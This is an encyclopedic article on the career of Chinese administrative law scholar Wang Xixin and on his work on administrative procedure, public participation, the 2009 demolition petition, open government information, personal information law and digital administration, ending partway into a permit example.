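# Wang Xixin: career and work in Chinese administrative law, from procedure to digital government

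## Education, university career and public posts

Wang Xixin (王锡锌, born 1968) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law, the law that governs how government bodies get, use and answer for their powers. He has taught at Peking University Law School since 1999, and held a senior post at China's Supreme People's Court from 2015 to 2017. His early work deals with the steps an agency must follow before it makes a decision, and with the public's part in those decisions. He later studied personal information, and then how governments use data platforms and algorithms to govern.

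### Administrative law and its scholars in China

Administrative law is a young field in China. Jiang Ming'an, an older colleague of Wang's at Peking University, recalled that when he offered a textbook manuscript to the country's main law publisher in the 1980s, the editor asked what administrative law was. He told the story in a speech that the newsletter Pekingnology translated as *Caging the Leviathan is the Dream and Pursuits of Chinese Scholars*. The main statutes came later, starting with the Administrative Litigation Law of 1989, which let people sue government agencies. Laws on penalties (1996), licensing (2003) and coercive measures (2011) followed. Jiang considers this the reverse of the usual order. People could sue first, and their lawsuits then exposed how few rules existed for judging an agency's conduct, which put pressure on the legislature to write them.

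Professors wrote much of the first drafts of these laws. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) passes most Chinese laws, and its Legislative Affairs Commission prepares the bills. In the late 1980s the commission set up an administrative law research group of 14 people from universities, the legislature's staff, the Supreme People's Court and the central government's legal office. The group spent six months on a general administrative law, found the scope too broad to manage and turned to the litigation statute. Wang joined the group in 1999.

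Such groups can draft laws and argue for them but do not make the final decision. In 1984 Jiang sat on a similar team that drafted a civil service law in about six months. The government did not issue interim rules based on the draft until 1993, and the full statute followed in 2005. Scholars also press for change from outside these groups. Wang, Jiang and three other Peking University professors petitioned the NPC Standing Committee to review the regulations on urban housing demolition, which the State Council, China's central government, later replaced. Jiang took part in most of what he describes and gives scholars much of the credit, but he also told his audience that they were "still far from our original dreams and goals".

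### Degrees, visiting posts and academic ranks

Wang comes from Jing county in Anhui province, according to Peking University's biography *WANG Xixin*. Most of the dates for his training and promotions come from one list, Peking University Law School's *Professor Wang Xixin, Constitutional Law and Administrative Law* (2014).

Wang received his first law degree in July 1990 from Zhongnan University of Politics and Laws in Wuhan. He then spent about a year in the city's Legislative Affairs Office, a type of office that drafts and checks a local government's rules. In 1991 he returned to Zhongnan, where he was a teaching assistant until 1993 and a lecturer from 1994 to 1998. For part of that time he also studied in Beijing at Peking University, which awarded him a master's degree in July 1996 and a doctorate in July 1999.

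Before finishing the doctorate he spent a year in the United States, at Columbia Law School from April 1998 and at Stanford from February to April 1999. The list has the Columbia stay ending in January 1999 in one place and in April in another. He was at Yale from September to December 2001, became a visiting research fellow at its China law center in August 2003, and completed a China–Yale leadership programme in June 2005. By 2019 he was also the Chinese-side director of a joint Peking–Yale center for law and policy reform. Comparative administrative law is one of the fields he teaches.

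Peking University hired Wang as a lecturer in July 1999, the month he received his doctorate, and also gave him a research post in its American Studies Center. He became an associate professor and assistant to the dean in August 2001, and a full professor with the right to supervise doctoral students in May 2007.

His advisory work began at the same time as his teaching. He belonged to the legislature's research group and, in July 1999, also joined a team of experts drafting an administrative procedure law. In September 2001 the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's General Office hired him as a contract research fellow, though the University of Pennsylvania biography *Xixin Wang* dates the start of this work to 2002. The standing committee of Hubei's provincial congress made him a legislative consultant in February 2002, and in May 2005 he became vice-chairman of the Beijing Law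 Society's administrative law section. He held these roles part-time alongside his university job, and could advise lawmakers but not vote. The legislature's research group drafted the laws on licensing and on coercive measures while he was a member, but there is no record of how much of either text was his work.

He returned to the United States as Bok Visiting International Professor at the University of Pennsylvania's law school in 2013, and as a distinguished visiting scholar at the university's center for the study of contemporary China in 2015. He has also been a visiting professor at Columbia, but his biographies don't give the date.

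### Posts at Peking University

Wang's longest-running institutional role is at the university's Constitutional and Administrative Law Research Center, which opened in December 1999 as the Public Law Research Center and took its present name in October 2002. It is one of the Ministry of Education's key research bases in the humanities and social sciences. It has four smaller centers, including the Center for Public Participation Studies and Supports, which Wang founded. According to the center's own profile, in Peking University Law School's *宪法与行政法方向*, its researchers helped draft more than twenty major national laws and advised on some fifty other laws and regulations. The center plans for about twenty master's students a year, and Wang has taught them administrative litigation and comparative administrative law.

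Wang's University of Pennsylvania biography listed him as the center's deputy director in 2015, while his Peking University biography lists him as director, a post he took later. On 18 October 2018 he succeeded Jiang Ming'an, who had led the center since its foundation, according to the center's quarterly bulletin (Peking University Law School, *宪法与行政法研究中心季度简报*, 2018). Wang then named Jiang honorary director and Shen Kui executive director. Wang was still director in April 2019.

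The head of such a center is responsible for its research programme and its dealings with ministries and other clients. Wang led three of the six projects registered for 2018, all begun before he became director. One, for the Ministry of Commerce, was on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization. Another, for the procuratorate (the public prosecutor's office) of Nanshan district in Shenzhen, was on lawsuits in the public interest. The third, for the internet company Baidu, was on privacy and data protection. It dates from February 2018, three years before China passed its Personal Information Protection Law, the general statute on how companies and state bodies handle personal information. Wang was thus working in the field early, and for a company with a direct interest in the eventual rules.

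At the law school he rose from assistant to the dean to deputy dean. A deputy dean typically runs part of a school's work, such as teaching, research or outside relations, under the dean. He held the post in 2018, but it is unclear when he first took it. A later, undated Peking University biography lists it as a former post. That biography must date from after October 2018, because it already lists him as director of the center.

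The same biography lists him as editor-in-chief of *Peking University Law Journal* (中外法学). The editor oversees the choice of articles, which can affect scholars' promotions because the journal is a "core journal", one of those on the lists Chinese universities use to judge publications. Wang had probably become editor by late 2018, since the law journals' association of the China Law Society, the national body for legal scholars, elected him a vice-president in the last quarter of that year. No start date for the editorship has come to light.

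He is also executive president of the university's Law and Development Academy, though his starting date is not known. In Chinese research institutes, the executive head usually runs the daily work, while the president may be a more senior figure with other duties.

### The Supreme People's Court, 2015–2017

Wang's only known judicial post was deputy chief judge in the administrative division of the Supreme People's Court. He held it from 2015 to 2017, according to the biographical note to *An Observation on China's Judicial Reform*, a talk he gave at the University of Melbourne in 2018. The division handles cases in which people or companies sue government bodies. A chief judge manages the division's work and can preside over its panels, and the deputies share those tasks. By law, the NPC Standing Committee appoints both the chief judge and the deputies on a proposal from the court's president.

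He arrived at the court during a busy period. A revised Administrative Litigation Law took effect in May 2015 and made it harder for courts to refuse to accept administrative cases. The legislature has continued to monitor this area. In November 2024 the court's president, Zhang Jun, gave the NPC Standing Committee a special report on ten years of administrative litigation, which include Wang's time there. *Zhang Jun delivering the specialized report* (2025), a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, surmises that the committee had asked for the report.

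The post was probably a temporary secondment (*guazhi*, 挂职), though neither of the biographies that mention it uses the term. Under the Shandong High People's Court's rules for its own staff, *干部挂职锻炼工作暂行办法* (2018), a person on *guazhi* works elsewhere but keeps the same employment relationship with the home institution. A professor on this kind of secondment keeps the professorship and later returns to it.

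Law professors had been taking temporary posts in legal institutions for two decades by the time Wang went to the court. Caixin's *In Depth* (2022) traces the practice to 1994, when the procuratorate of Beijing's Haidian district took in Jiang Wei, a 37-year-old professor from Renmin University, as a deputy head, and Renmin's law school offered to keep sending senior scholars in turn. The Supreme People's Court proposed its own exchange with law schools in 2012. Xinhua's *6位法学专家挂职最高法副厅岗位* (2013) reports that the court received six scholars the following January for temporary posts at deputy-department level, a fairly senior civil service rank. One of them was Xue Gangling, then dean of law at China University of Political Science and Law and, like Wang, a specialist in administrative law. The court still had seconded scholars in 2018, when Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Bridging Chinese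 academia & “the system” (updated)* (2018) described the arrangement and compared it with the German practice of appointing law professors as judges.

Wang was not among the six of 2013, but his case looks like theirs. Already an established professor, he took a deputy's post in a division that matched his field, stayed about two years, and by 2018 was deputy dean of the law school he came from. A permanent move to the bench would normally have ended his professorship, and there is no sign that it ever lapsed. The post was therefore most likely a secondment, but this remains unconfirmed without a notice from the court or the university calling it *guazhi*.

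### The reported move to Renmin University

Wang was apparently still a professor at Peking University in September 2025, when the journal *Global Law Review* published an article on digital administration that he signed with that title. This is the best dated evidence of his post, though it conflicts with a report that he left for Renmin University of China, another leading law school in Beijing.

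Peking University Law School's website also still listed him as full-time faculty in a copy stored in July 2026, but the page was out of date. It is dated 2014, and the last career step on it is the professorship of 2007. Since nobody had updated it to include the court post, the deputy deanship or the directorship of the research center, it could easily have missed a departure too.

Wang's post at Peking University is confirmed up to September 2025. A later move to Renmin has been reported, but no faculty page, appointment notice or signed article found so far places him there. An article by Wang in one of Renmin's journals would be weak evidence of a move, because Chinese law journals regularly print work by scholars from other universities.

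## Administrative procedure, public participation and government transparency

Wang's later work on participation and open government grew out of his early work on procedure. All three subjects concern what an agency owes people before it makes a decision about them. He worked on them as a scholar, as a drafter of legislation, and as a petitioner in the dispute over housing demolition.

### A general law on administrative procedure

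When Wang was finishing his doctorate, Chinese agencies had few duties to give notice, hear the people affected or state reasons. Most existing procedures were internal to the bureaucracy. In *Administrative Procedure Reforms in China's Rule of Law Context* (1998), Wang described how officials asked their superiors for opinions and approval and reported cases to them. Agencies did not have to publish these internal rules, so people were sometimes subject to what he called "secret laws".

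Wang argued for reform on the practical ground that constitutional rights meant little until a statute set out how to use them. Citizens had a constitutional right to complain about state bodies, but could do little with it until the Administrative Litigation Law came into force in 1990. The right to compensation for official wrongdoing had no such statute until 1995.

He also thought procedural rules suited a country as uneven as China. Laws about who gets what depend on some agreement about values, and on conditions that differ between a rich coastal city and a poor inland county. A rule that the decision-maker must be impartial works in both places, and officials don't have to rewrite it whenever the economy changes. However, this argument doesn't account for the trained staff and time that hearings require, both of which are scarcer in poor counties.

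China already had a partial model in the Administrative Punishment Law of 1996. An agency that plans to shut down a business, revoke a licence or impose a large fine must tell the person concerned that they can ask for a hearing. The person has three days to ask. The agency then gives seven days' notice, opens the hearing to the public unless it involves secrets or privacy, and appoints someone other than the investigator to preside. The person can bring counsel and challenge the evidence. The penalty is invalid if the agency fails to explain the facts and reasons for it before deciding.

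Wang saw two gaps in these rules. Detention carried no right to a hearing, even though it takes away a person's liberty. The law also did not clearly require the agency to base its decision on the hearing record, so an official could hold a hearing and then decide on other grounds.

A general procedure law would extend duties of this kind across government. The 1998 plan was for a statute with common principles, such as impartiality and transparency, and general rules for both individual decisions and rule-making. Scholars and officials disagreed about how to balance fairness against efficiency and which rights individuals should have.

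The legislature's staff wanted to start with separate laws on licensing, fees, compulsory enforcement and administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews a disputed decision. They hoped to finish these within five years and have the general law passed by 2010. Wang's University of Pennsylvania biography calls him a major drafter of the general law from 2001, two years after he joined its expert group.

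For a time, China seemed likely to pass a unified administrative procedure law. Feng Jun and Liu Cuixiao (2001), reviewing the previous year's scholarship, expected the country's entry into the World Trade Organization to put pressure on the legislature to pass one. According to Lai Chu-hung's master's thesis at National Taiwan University, by 2007 the law was on the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan and the committee's staff were studying a draft by scholars. Wang published a book on the idea and institutions of procedure law the same year.

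The plan's first step ran past 2010, the target date for the general statute. The reconsideration law passed in 1999, but the compulsory enforcement law did not pass until 2011. There is no sign that China had enacted the general statute by December 2026.

Local governments meanwhile issued their own procedure rules, beginning with Hunan province in 2008. According to Ma Huaide and Wang Ding's review of the field, *2017年行政法学研究述评* (2018), the senior administrative lawyer Ying Songnian described this as a route from local rules to national ones, and Ye Bifeng of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences was still calling for unified procedure legislation in 2017.

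Wang's forecasts were only partly accurate. In 1998 he saw little chance that the Legislation Law, which governs how laws and regulations are made, would pass soon, but it passed in 2000. He also expected the leadership to accept procedural reform more easily than substantive reform. The separate procedural statutes support this view to some extent, but China has not enacted a general administrative procedure law, perhaps because it would bind every agency at once.

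### Why legal authority is not enough

Public participation means that affected people and organised groups take part in making rules and administrative decisions. Wang's case for it starts from the difference between legality and legitimacy. A decision is legal if a statute permits it, but it is legitimate only if people have good reason to accept it. Citing the statute is not enough, because people can also ask why they should accept the statute.

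Wang drew on the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas to argue that democratic procedures justify their results. He wrote that if law simply expresses the leaders' will, backed by force and with nothing to check arbitrary choices, the rule of law is "no different from the rule of a person".

The problem was acute in China because government bodies wrote so many of the rules. Wang cited an official count of 339 laws from the national legislature, 780 State Council regulations and more than 6,300 local rules. For a State Council regulation, a ministry or the council's legal office wrote a draft and sent it to other ministries, the provinces and, in later years, selected scholars. Ministries bargained over their powers and interests, and the premier made the final decision. The people who would have to obey the regulation had no part in the process.

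Statutes also left agencies a great deal of choice. The law on unfair competition, for example, allowed some fines to range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan. Such a law sets out why an agency may fine a company but leaves the agency to decide whether one company pays ten times as much as another. Wang thought that people affected by such decisions should have a say in them, both to make arbitrary decisions less likely and to build public confidence. He cited psychological research suggesting that taking part in a legal process helps meet people's need for justice. That finding should also worry reformers, because people might be more content after a hearing even if it changed nothing.

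Wang published a book on public participation and the administrative process, *公众参与和行政过程*, in 2007. His article *公众参与和中国法治变革的动力模式* (2008) made a more political argument about what drives legal reform in China. The government had pushed reform from above for thirty years. Wang thought this was reasonable at the start, but he expected the push to weaken and wanted pressure from below to supplement it. In 1998 he had noted that the executive seemed unwilling to give up its privileges and power, which is one reason to doubt that it would keep reforming itself.

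However, a right to be heard gives residents little power if each household faces the city and the developer alone. A developer has money, staff and a large stake in the project. There may be hundreds of residents, each with a smaller stake, and they have to find one another and agree on a position before they can bargain together. In a lecture that Peking University Law School (2010) printed in its alumni magazine, Wang described how officials exploit this difficulty. Once they have settled a redevelopment plan, they "mobilise" the residents by preventing collective action and winning households over separately. The few who hold out are then easy to deal with.

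### The demolition petition of December 2009

Wang gave that lecture during a national argument about forced demolition. On 13 November 2009 Tang Fuzhen, a woman in Chengdu, set herself on fire while trying to stop a government-organised crew from demolishing her building. She died on 29 November. Wang, a regular commentator for the state broadcaster CCTV, discussed the case on air on 3 December. He had wanted to make four programmes in a row about demolition, but a notice ended the series at the third.

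On 7 December he, Jiang Ming'an and their colleagues Shen Kui, Chen Duanhong and Qian Mingxing petitioned the NPC Standing Committee to review the demolition regulation. The committee can review State Council regulations because they rank below the constitution and national laws.

Under the regulation, a city first changed its land-use plan, took back the right to use the land and gave that right to a developer. The developer used the approval documents to get a demolition permit, and only then discussed compensation with the residents. If they could not agree, the housing authority ruled on the dispute. If the housing authority was itself carrying out the demolition, the local government ruled instead. Jiang objected that this broke the principle that nobody should judge their own case. Residents could go to court, but the demolition continued during the case.

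The professors relied on the constitution, the Property Law and the Urban Real Estate Administration Law. These allow the state to take property in the public interest if it pays compensation. The petition drew three conclusions from them:

- Payment is part of expropriation, so the state has not completed a taking until it has paid. The regulation separated the two.
- Only the state can expropriate, so the state must pay. The regulation left developers and residents to negotiate compensation as if they were equal private parties.
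- Demolition can begin only after expropriation and compensation. The regulation let a developer with rights to the land knock down a house that still belonged to someone else.

Wang thought the conflict was easy to spot. He had written about it years earlier, and others had petitioned before him. He believed the regulation survived because powerful people gained from it. In some places land sales brought in a third or even half of local government revenue, and cities could profit only if they paid residents much less than they received from developers.

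The petition dealt with expropriation and payment, but Wang said the problem began earlier, with planning. Once a city had rezoned a neighbourhood for business, the houses had to be demolished and only the price was left to settle. He cited a notice from Tianjin that gave residents 40 days to move. Officials also decided by themselves what counted as the public interest. Wang used the renewal of old districts as an example of how hard that is to define, because the same project improves the city and earns the developer a profit. He wanted public discussion to decide whether a project served the public, and market valuation to set the price. Commercial projects would need the owners' consent.

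Even scholars disagreed about whether to pay owners market prices. Some argued that owners should receive only what their homes had cost to build, because public investment and the growth of the city had created the rest of the value. Wang replied that, by this logic, anyone who sold a flat at a profit would have to hand the gain to the government. His argument works against taking the whole gain but is weaker against taxing part of it, as many countries do.

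The State Council, which had issued the regulation, responded quickly. Its Legislative Affairs Office invited the five professors to a meeting on 16 December about revising the regulation, and on 29 January 2010 it published a draft replacement of 41 articles for public comment. The NPC Standing Committee, to which the professors had written, appears never to have ruled publicly on whether the regulation was lawful.

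The State Council issued the final replacement in January 2011. It made local governments responsible for both expropriation and compensation, required them to pay before residents moved out, and set the market price of similar property as the minimum payment. Agencies could no longer order forced demolition themselves and had to apply to a court. The new rules closely match the petition on these points.

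They did less to provide the participation Wang wanted. The regulation's list of public-interest purposes includes government-run renewal of run-down old districts, the kind of project he had found hard to classify. Residents can comment on the compensation plan, and in old-district renewal the government must hold a hearing if most of them think the plan violates the regulation. By that stage, though, the discussion is again mainly about compensation.

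Work on the reform began before the petition. Officials told the professors that they had been studying the matter all along, and Wang himself said the legislature's staff had worked on an expropriation law since 2007. Tang's death and the press coverage also added pressure at the time. The similarities between the petition and the final text do not prove influence, because anyone applying the Property Law carefully would have reached much the same conclusions.

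The petition probably affected the timing and openness of the work. Wang had complained that officials did their research behind closed doors and without a deadline. Nine days after the petition, they were meeting their critics, and within two months they had published a draft, though they took another year to finish.

### Open government information

China's open government information regulations, issued by the State Council and in force since 2008, require agencies to publish certain information and answer requests for it. This gives residents a way to find out more about government plans, which they can do little about if they first learn of them from a demolition notice.

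Wang's Center for Public Participation Studies and Supports monitored how open agencies were and helped people request information. In 2011 it published its report on administrative transparency for 2009 and a citizens' guide to the system. Peng Chun, who worked at the center in 2009 and 2010, wrote the guide's chapter on land information, according to his Peking University Law School profile. A report for 2015 followed in 2016, and its title referred to the transparency of "national governance" instead of administration alone.

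Some people filed far more information requests than officials had expected, and courts began to turn them away. In the best-known case, Lu Hongxia and two relatives in Nantong, Jiangsu province, filed at least 94 requests in about two years. In 2015 a local court dismissed Lu's lawsuit as an abuse of the right to information and the right to sue. It found that the family's real aim was to pressure the government into paying more compensation for a demolition. The Supreme People's Court published the case in its gazette, which encouraged other courts to follow it.

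The Nantong court's reasoning carried a risk, though the court may well have read the family's motives correctly. Because the 2008 regulations did not define abuse, an agency could apply the same label to a persistent critic with good reasons for asking. Wang's account of demolition suggests that such families file so many requests because they have little say while the city is making its plans, and so use whatever legal means they have later.

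In a 2017 article on abuse of the right to know, published the year his post at the Supreme People's Court ended, Wang accepted that people could abuse the right. According to Ma and Wang Ding's summary, he proposed principles for exercising the right, a classification of abusive conduct and tests for identifying it. He meant these to limit the discretion of agencies and judges as well as to restrain abusive applicants. This resembles his earlier approach to administrative penalties, which also let officials keep their power but required them to meet set conditions before using it.

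Other scholars struck a different balance. Zhang Jiansheng of Zhejiang University defended an existing rule that limited requests to the applicant's own needs, though he thought China should drop it when conditions allowed. Wang Guisong of Renmin University argued that the right to know belongs to every citizen, so anyone who has made a request should be able to sue over the answer without showing a special interest. Neither was replying to Wang Xixin, and no direct reply to his article has come to light. Peng had written in English about abusive requests a year before Wang Xixin did.

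The State Council's 2019 revision of the regulations removed the limit that Zhang had defended, so applicants no longer had to connect a request to their own needs. The revised regulations also allow agencies to ask for an explanation when someone's requests clearly exceed a reasonable number or frequency, and to refuse the requests if the explanation is unreasonable. This power is narrower than a general power to reject "abuse", but the agency is still the first to judge how many requests are too many.

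## Personal information as a matter of public law

In early 2020, about two years after his Baidu project began, Wang and Cai Peiru published an article on how to protect people's dignity in handling personal information while giving companies economic incentives. Cheng Xiao, a civil lawyer at Tsinghua University, recommended the article that year. His *论我国民法典中的个人信息合理使用制度* (2020) counted it as part of a consensus among public and civil lawyers that the law should balance protection against use.

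Wang broke with the civil lawyers a year later, while the legislature was working on the Personal Information Protection Law. In *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* (2022), Zhang Xiang, a constitutional lawyer at Peking University, traces the change through three articles that Wang published in 2021. In the first, Wang proposed that the law no longer base protection on a civil right, but on a constitutional right to have one's information protected. In the second, he and Peng Chun, who had worked at his transparency center, based that right on the constitution's guarantee of personal dignity. The third, on the bundle of personal information rights, appeared in November, the month the statute took effect.

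Wang's reason was that individuals have less power than the organisations that hold their data. He called the platforms' advantage "data power" (数据权力). A user can in theory refuse an app's terms, but has little more bargaining power than a resident negotiating with a city and a developer over a demolition.

### A civil right or a public protection

The Civil Code of May 2020 covers privacy and personal information in the same chapter. It recognises a right to privacy, but provides only that the law protects personal information. Cheng explains that some of those involved feared that a full "right to personal information" would give people too much control and obstruct the flow of data.

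Civil lawyers disagreed about how much control people should have over their personal information. Wang Liming of Renmin University thought that individuals had exclusive control, so others generally needed their consent to collect or use the information. In *个人信息民法保护的模式选择*, Wang Cheng, Wang Xixin's colleague at Peking University, argued for a full civil right alongside the other personality rights, which protect things like a person's name, image and reputation. Cheng took a more moderate view, describing personal information as a personality interest that people can license to others and defend in court, but do not control absolutely.

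Wang and other public lawyers started from the constitution. They drew on a German theory that each basic right both stops the state from intruding on people and obliges it to protect them from others, including companies. On this theory, the legislature was carrying out its constitutional duty of protection when it passed a data protection law.

Both sides can cite the Personal Information Protection Law. Its phrase "personal information rights and interests" leaves the old argument unresolved. It also states that it was made "in accordance with the constitution", wording the drafters added only in the third draft. Wang Qinghua of Beijing Normal University, in *个人信息权的体系化解释* (2022), concludes that the statute is public law and takes priority over the Civil Code when the two conflict. Wang Liming and Ding Xiaodong, in *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用* (2021), call the Code the statute's foundation.

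The two positions often lead to the same result. In slides published by Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, Wang Liming describes the statute's private law rules as special rules and the Code's as general ones. Special rules normally take priority, so the statute would still prevail in a conflict. The choice matters more when the statute is silent and a court must decide where to look for an answer.

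### The bundle of rights as a set of tools

The statute gives people rights to know and decide how their information is used, to consult and copy it, and to have it corrected or deleted. They hold these rights against "handlers", the organisations or individuals who decide why and how to process the information. In *The Bundle of Personal Information Rights from the Perspective of State Protection*, Wang argues that civil lawyers misunderstand these rights when they treat them as a single private right based on individual control.

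Wang argues that these rights come from the state's duty to protect people from harmful data handling. The state fulfils this duty partly by giving people legal powers of their own. He calls the rights "a means and a tool of protection granted to individuals by the state". People do not hold them as owners of their data, so the legislature has considerable freedom to shape the rights, provided that they still protect people.

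In Wang's account, these rights let individuals check the handler's conduct. A user who obtains a copy of her file, for instance, can see whether the company collected more than it needed, and can then ask for corrections or deletion.

The rights also help the state regulate. Regulators cannot inspect every database, but millions of users can ask questions, find violations and report them. Wang therefore calls the rights "instrumental", meaning that their value depends on how well they protect people and control handlers.

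Wang concludes that procedural fairness requires that people know what is happening to their data, take part in decisions about it and be able to negotiate. He had made similar demands of government agencies in his work on participation. The statute similarly requires companies to give reasons when they refuse a request.

Fairness also requires a reasonable division of rights and duties between individuals and handlers. Relying on consent alone puts much of the burden on users, who have to read long privacy policies and judge risks they cannot see. The statute moves some of this burden to companies, for example by requiring a handler facing a claim for damages to prove that it was not at fault. Wang's principle supports such a rule, but the word "reasonable" does not determine how much of the burden a company should bear in a given case.

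Wang gives regulators the main role in controlling the risks of data handling and limits civil liability to cases where someone has suffered actual damage to their private interests. The statute gives the courts a somewhat larger role than he does, because a provision added in the third draft lets people sue a handler that refuses their request. *违法处理个人信息行政责任与民事责任的衔接* (2024) proposes combining the two routes by encouraging people to wait for a regulator's finding and then use it in a civil suit, while still allowing them to sue first.

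### Deleting location records

To see how the two readings differ, suppose a woman who has used a running app for two years withdraws her consent to location tracking and asks the company to delete her records.

In the simplest case, both readings lead to the same result for her. The statute classes a person's movements as sensitive information and requires the handler to delete information when the person withdraws consent. If the company refuses, she can sue. A civil lawyer would say that the company is infringing her personality interest, while Wang would say that she is using a power the state gave her to check the company.

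The two readings of the statute lead to different results when a company has ignored a user's deletion request along with thousands of similar ones. A civil suit decides only whether the company must delete her records, and other users have to bring their own claims. On Wang's reading, her complaint is also evidence that the company's system is failing, so the regulator should order the company to change its practice for everyone. The statute allows both responses, but Wang's reading makes the regulator's order the main remedy.

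The difficulty of deletion may also affect the answer, since old records can remain in backups that are hard to erase. If she has a strong right of control, that difficulty is a weak excuse for keeping them. Wang's approach would weigh the difficulty against the protection she gains. The statute comes closer to his approach here, because if deletion is technically difficult, the company may keep the records but must stop using them for anything except storage and security.

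The results differ most clearly when the statute has no express rule. Suppose the company has already passed her records to advertisers, and she wants it to tell them to delete their copies, which the statute does not expressly require. A court that starts from a private right could derive a new duty from that right, because deleting the company's records does little for her if the advertisers keep their copies. On Wang's reading, the court could interpret the existing rules in light of their protective purpose, but her claim to a duty that the legislature did not create would be weaker.

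### The case for a right

In *捍卫权利模式* (2022), Zhu Zhen, a legal theorist at Jilin University, considers this ability to generate new duties a major advantage of rights. He criticizes the first of Wang's 2021 articles, which contrasted protection through rights with protection through state power. In the power model, the legislature protects people by placing duties on those who collect data.

Critics of the rights model often argue that personal information cannot belong to individuals alone because it has public uses. Zhu agrees that it has public uses but rejects the conclusion. The free flow of information and the digital economy are public goods, but so is a society in which people have privacy. Some public interests therefore support an individual right, which can have limits and still be a right.

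Zhu then borrows a thought experiment from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined a world much like ours but without rights. People there might treat one another well, but nobody could demand good treatment as their due. Feinberg thought the ability to make such claims was central to self-respect. Zhu applies the point to data. If the law only tells companies how to behave, users depend on the legislature to write the right duties and on officials to enforce them. A right makes the company answerable to the user, who has some control over whether it must perform its duty.

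This objection is stronger against Wang's first article than against his third. The bundle article gives individuals an active role, and the statute lets them sue over refused requests. The runner can make a claim on either theory. Zhu's argument still has force in the advertiser case, where the runner needs a duty that is not on the statutory list. Zhu is also more moderate than his title ("defending the rights model") suggests. He agrees that a data protection law should consist mainly of duties and that private lawsuits may be inefficient.

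Wang Xixin criticises civil lawyers for relying on individual control, which fits Wang Liming's position better than Cheng's. Cheng rejects absolute control and allows others to use information without consent for purposes such as news reporting and public health. He and Wang Xixin therefore disagree less than the contrast between "private right" and "state protection" implies. In *欧盟法上的个人数据受保护权研究* (2021), Wang Xixin's co-author Cai combines the two approaches. She recommends a constitutional right to protection alongside a civil interest, and treats the individual rights in the statute as procedural.

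### Two constitutional objections

Zhang agrees with Wang that the protection of personal information should be based on the constitution, but he puts more weight on the individual's right against the state. Wang's "bundle" consists of statutory rights, such as the rights to consult and delete one's information, while Zhang's consists of basic constitutional rights, mainly personal dignity and the secrecy of correspondence, and could grow to include others such as equality.

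Zhang thinks these rights exist to let people develop their personalities freely. He would ask whether the app's use of the runner's records interferes with her life, for example by profiling her and narrowing what she sees. Encrypting the data or removing her identity from it might then help her more than a right to delete the data. Zhang also points out that companies have constitutional rights, including property and the freedom to run a business. When the state protects the runner, it restricts the company, so it needs legal authority and must keep the restriction proportionate.

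In *个人信息国家保护义务理论的反思与重塑*, Li Haiping argues that the duty-of-protection theory cannot explain why private companies bear public law duties. The constitutional duty falls on the state, which explains why the state must pass laws and supervise companies, but does not by itself show why a running app should owe its users duties like those of a government agency.

The app may owe these duties because the legislature imposed them. Wang Qinghua argues roughly this, saying that Chinese courts cannot apply basic rights directly and that the legislature must turn them into specific rules. This explains why the duties are binding, but not why they look like public law. Wang Xixin's idea of data power explains this better, since a platform that dominates its users might reasonably face the kinds of limits that apply to the state. However, that argument moves towards Li's own solution of extending the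 constitutional right to some extent to private handlers.

No published reply by Wang to Zhu, Zhang or Li has come to light.

### When the state handles the data

The duty-of-protection theory is hardest to defend when the state itself holds the information, because people may then need protection from the same state that is supposed to protect them. Zheng Xianjun of Capital Normal University, in *论数据权利保护的宪法规范逻辑* (2024), objects that the theory weakens the basic right as a defence against public power.

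In a 2022 article, Wang proposed a framework for judging whether government handling of personal information is legal. Its central condition comes from the statute, which allows agencies to handle personal information without consent when this is necessary for their statutory duties. They must stay within the powers and procedures set by laws and State Council regulations. Zhao Hong of China University of Political Science and Law, in *告知同意在政府履职行为中的适用与限制* (2022), explains how to apply this condition, though Wang's steps may differ in detail.

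Suppose a disease-control agency asks the running app for location records during an outbreak. On Zhao's approach, the agency must point to a legal power that covers this task, not just to its status as a state body. It must then show that it needs the records. It might need the movements of people who were near an infected person on certain days, but it would not need two years of every user's runs. The agency must also keep to its stated purpose, so it could not later use the records to trace debtors.

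Consent has a limited role in this test. Zhao notes that agencies still need it in some cases, especially for sensitive information. But Zhang argues that if no law expressly or implicitly allows an agency to handle the data, the runner's consent does not make doing so lawful. This protects people who feel unable to refuse an official.

The test is only as strict as the laws that define an agency's duties, and Zhang finds many of them incomplete. The law on identity cards, for example, mainly requires officials to keep information confidential and gives little guidance on the other stages of handling it. He also considers the remedies inadequate, because the statute's penalty rule for state bodies relies on orders to correct the violation and internal discipline. Wang Qinghua, however, reads the provision on refused requests as allowing an administrative lawsuit when the handler is a state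 body.

The runner can take that route only if she knows the agency has her records. The statute normally requires agencies to notify people, but makes exceptions for confidentiality and for cases where notice would obstruct the agency's duties. If an exception applies, she may never learn enough to make the request that would let her sue. The problem is worse when agencies share her records with one another.

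## Digital administration and the shift of power inside government

When one government agency shares its records with another, the second agency may gain some of the first one's power without any change in the law. Wang developed this point between 2022 and 2025 in a series of articles on digital administration (数字行政), government activity that runs on data platforms, algorithms and automated systems.

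### The articles from 2022 to 2025

The first article, *数治与法治* (2022), contrasts rule by data with the rule of law. Zhang Qingbo of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law cites it in *The Rule-of-Law Risks of Digital Empowerment in Government Regulation and Responses Thereto* (2025) for the warning that agencies act unlawfully if they collect personal data first and look for a use later. He also draws on its concern that mass monitoring can intrude on private life and discourage people from speaking freely.

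In *数字行政的法治逻辑及风险* (2023), on the legal logic and risks of digital administration, Wang wrote that agencies adopt data tools and artificial intelligence because they face complicated risks that cross regions and departments, and because the technology helps them supervise more effectively.

*政务数据汇集的风险及其法律控制* (2024) is about the pooling of government data. Wang warned that large stores of data are exposed to leaks and tampering. He also argued that an agency holding key data can become a hub for the others and gain control over them.

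Wang's 2025 article in *Global Law Review*, titled in English *Digital Administration and New Logic for the Allocation of Administrative Power*, extended this argument to organisation law, which sets up agencies and divides powers among them. The article opened a themed discussion in the journal. Wang thanked a doctoral student, Huang Zhijie, for gathering much of the material and discussing some of the main ideas.

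No 2026 article by Wang has been found, on large language models or anything else. The abstract of the 2025 article mentions large models, but his examples are mostly databases, approval platforms and traffic cameras.

### From paper to data

Suppose a man applies to his district's market regulation office for a permit to open a café. In a paper-based office, an official reads the application, checks the premises and drafts a decision, which a superior signs. If they refuse him, the file shows who wrote the draft, who changed it and who approved it.

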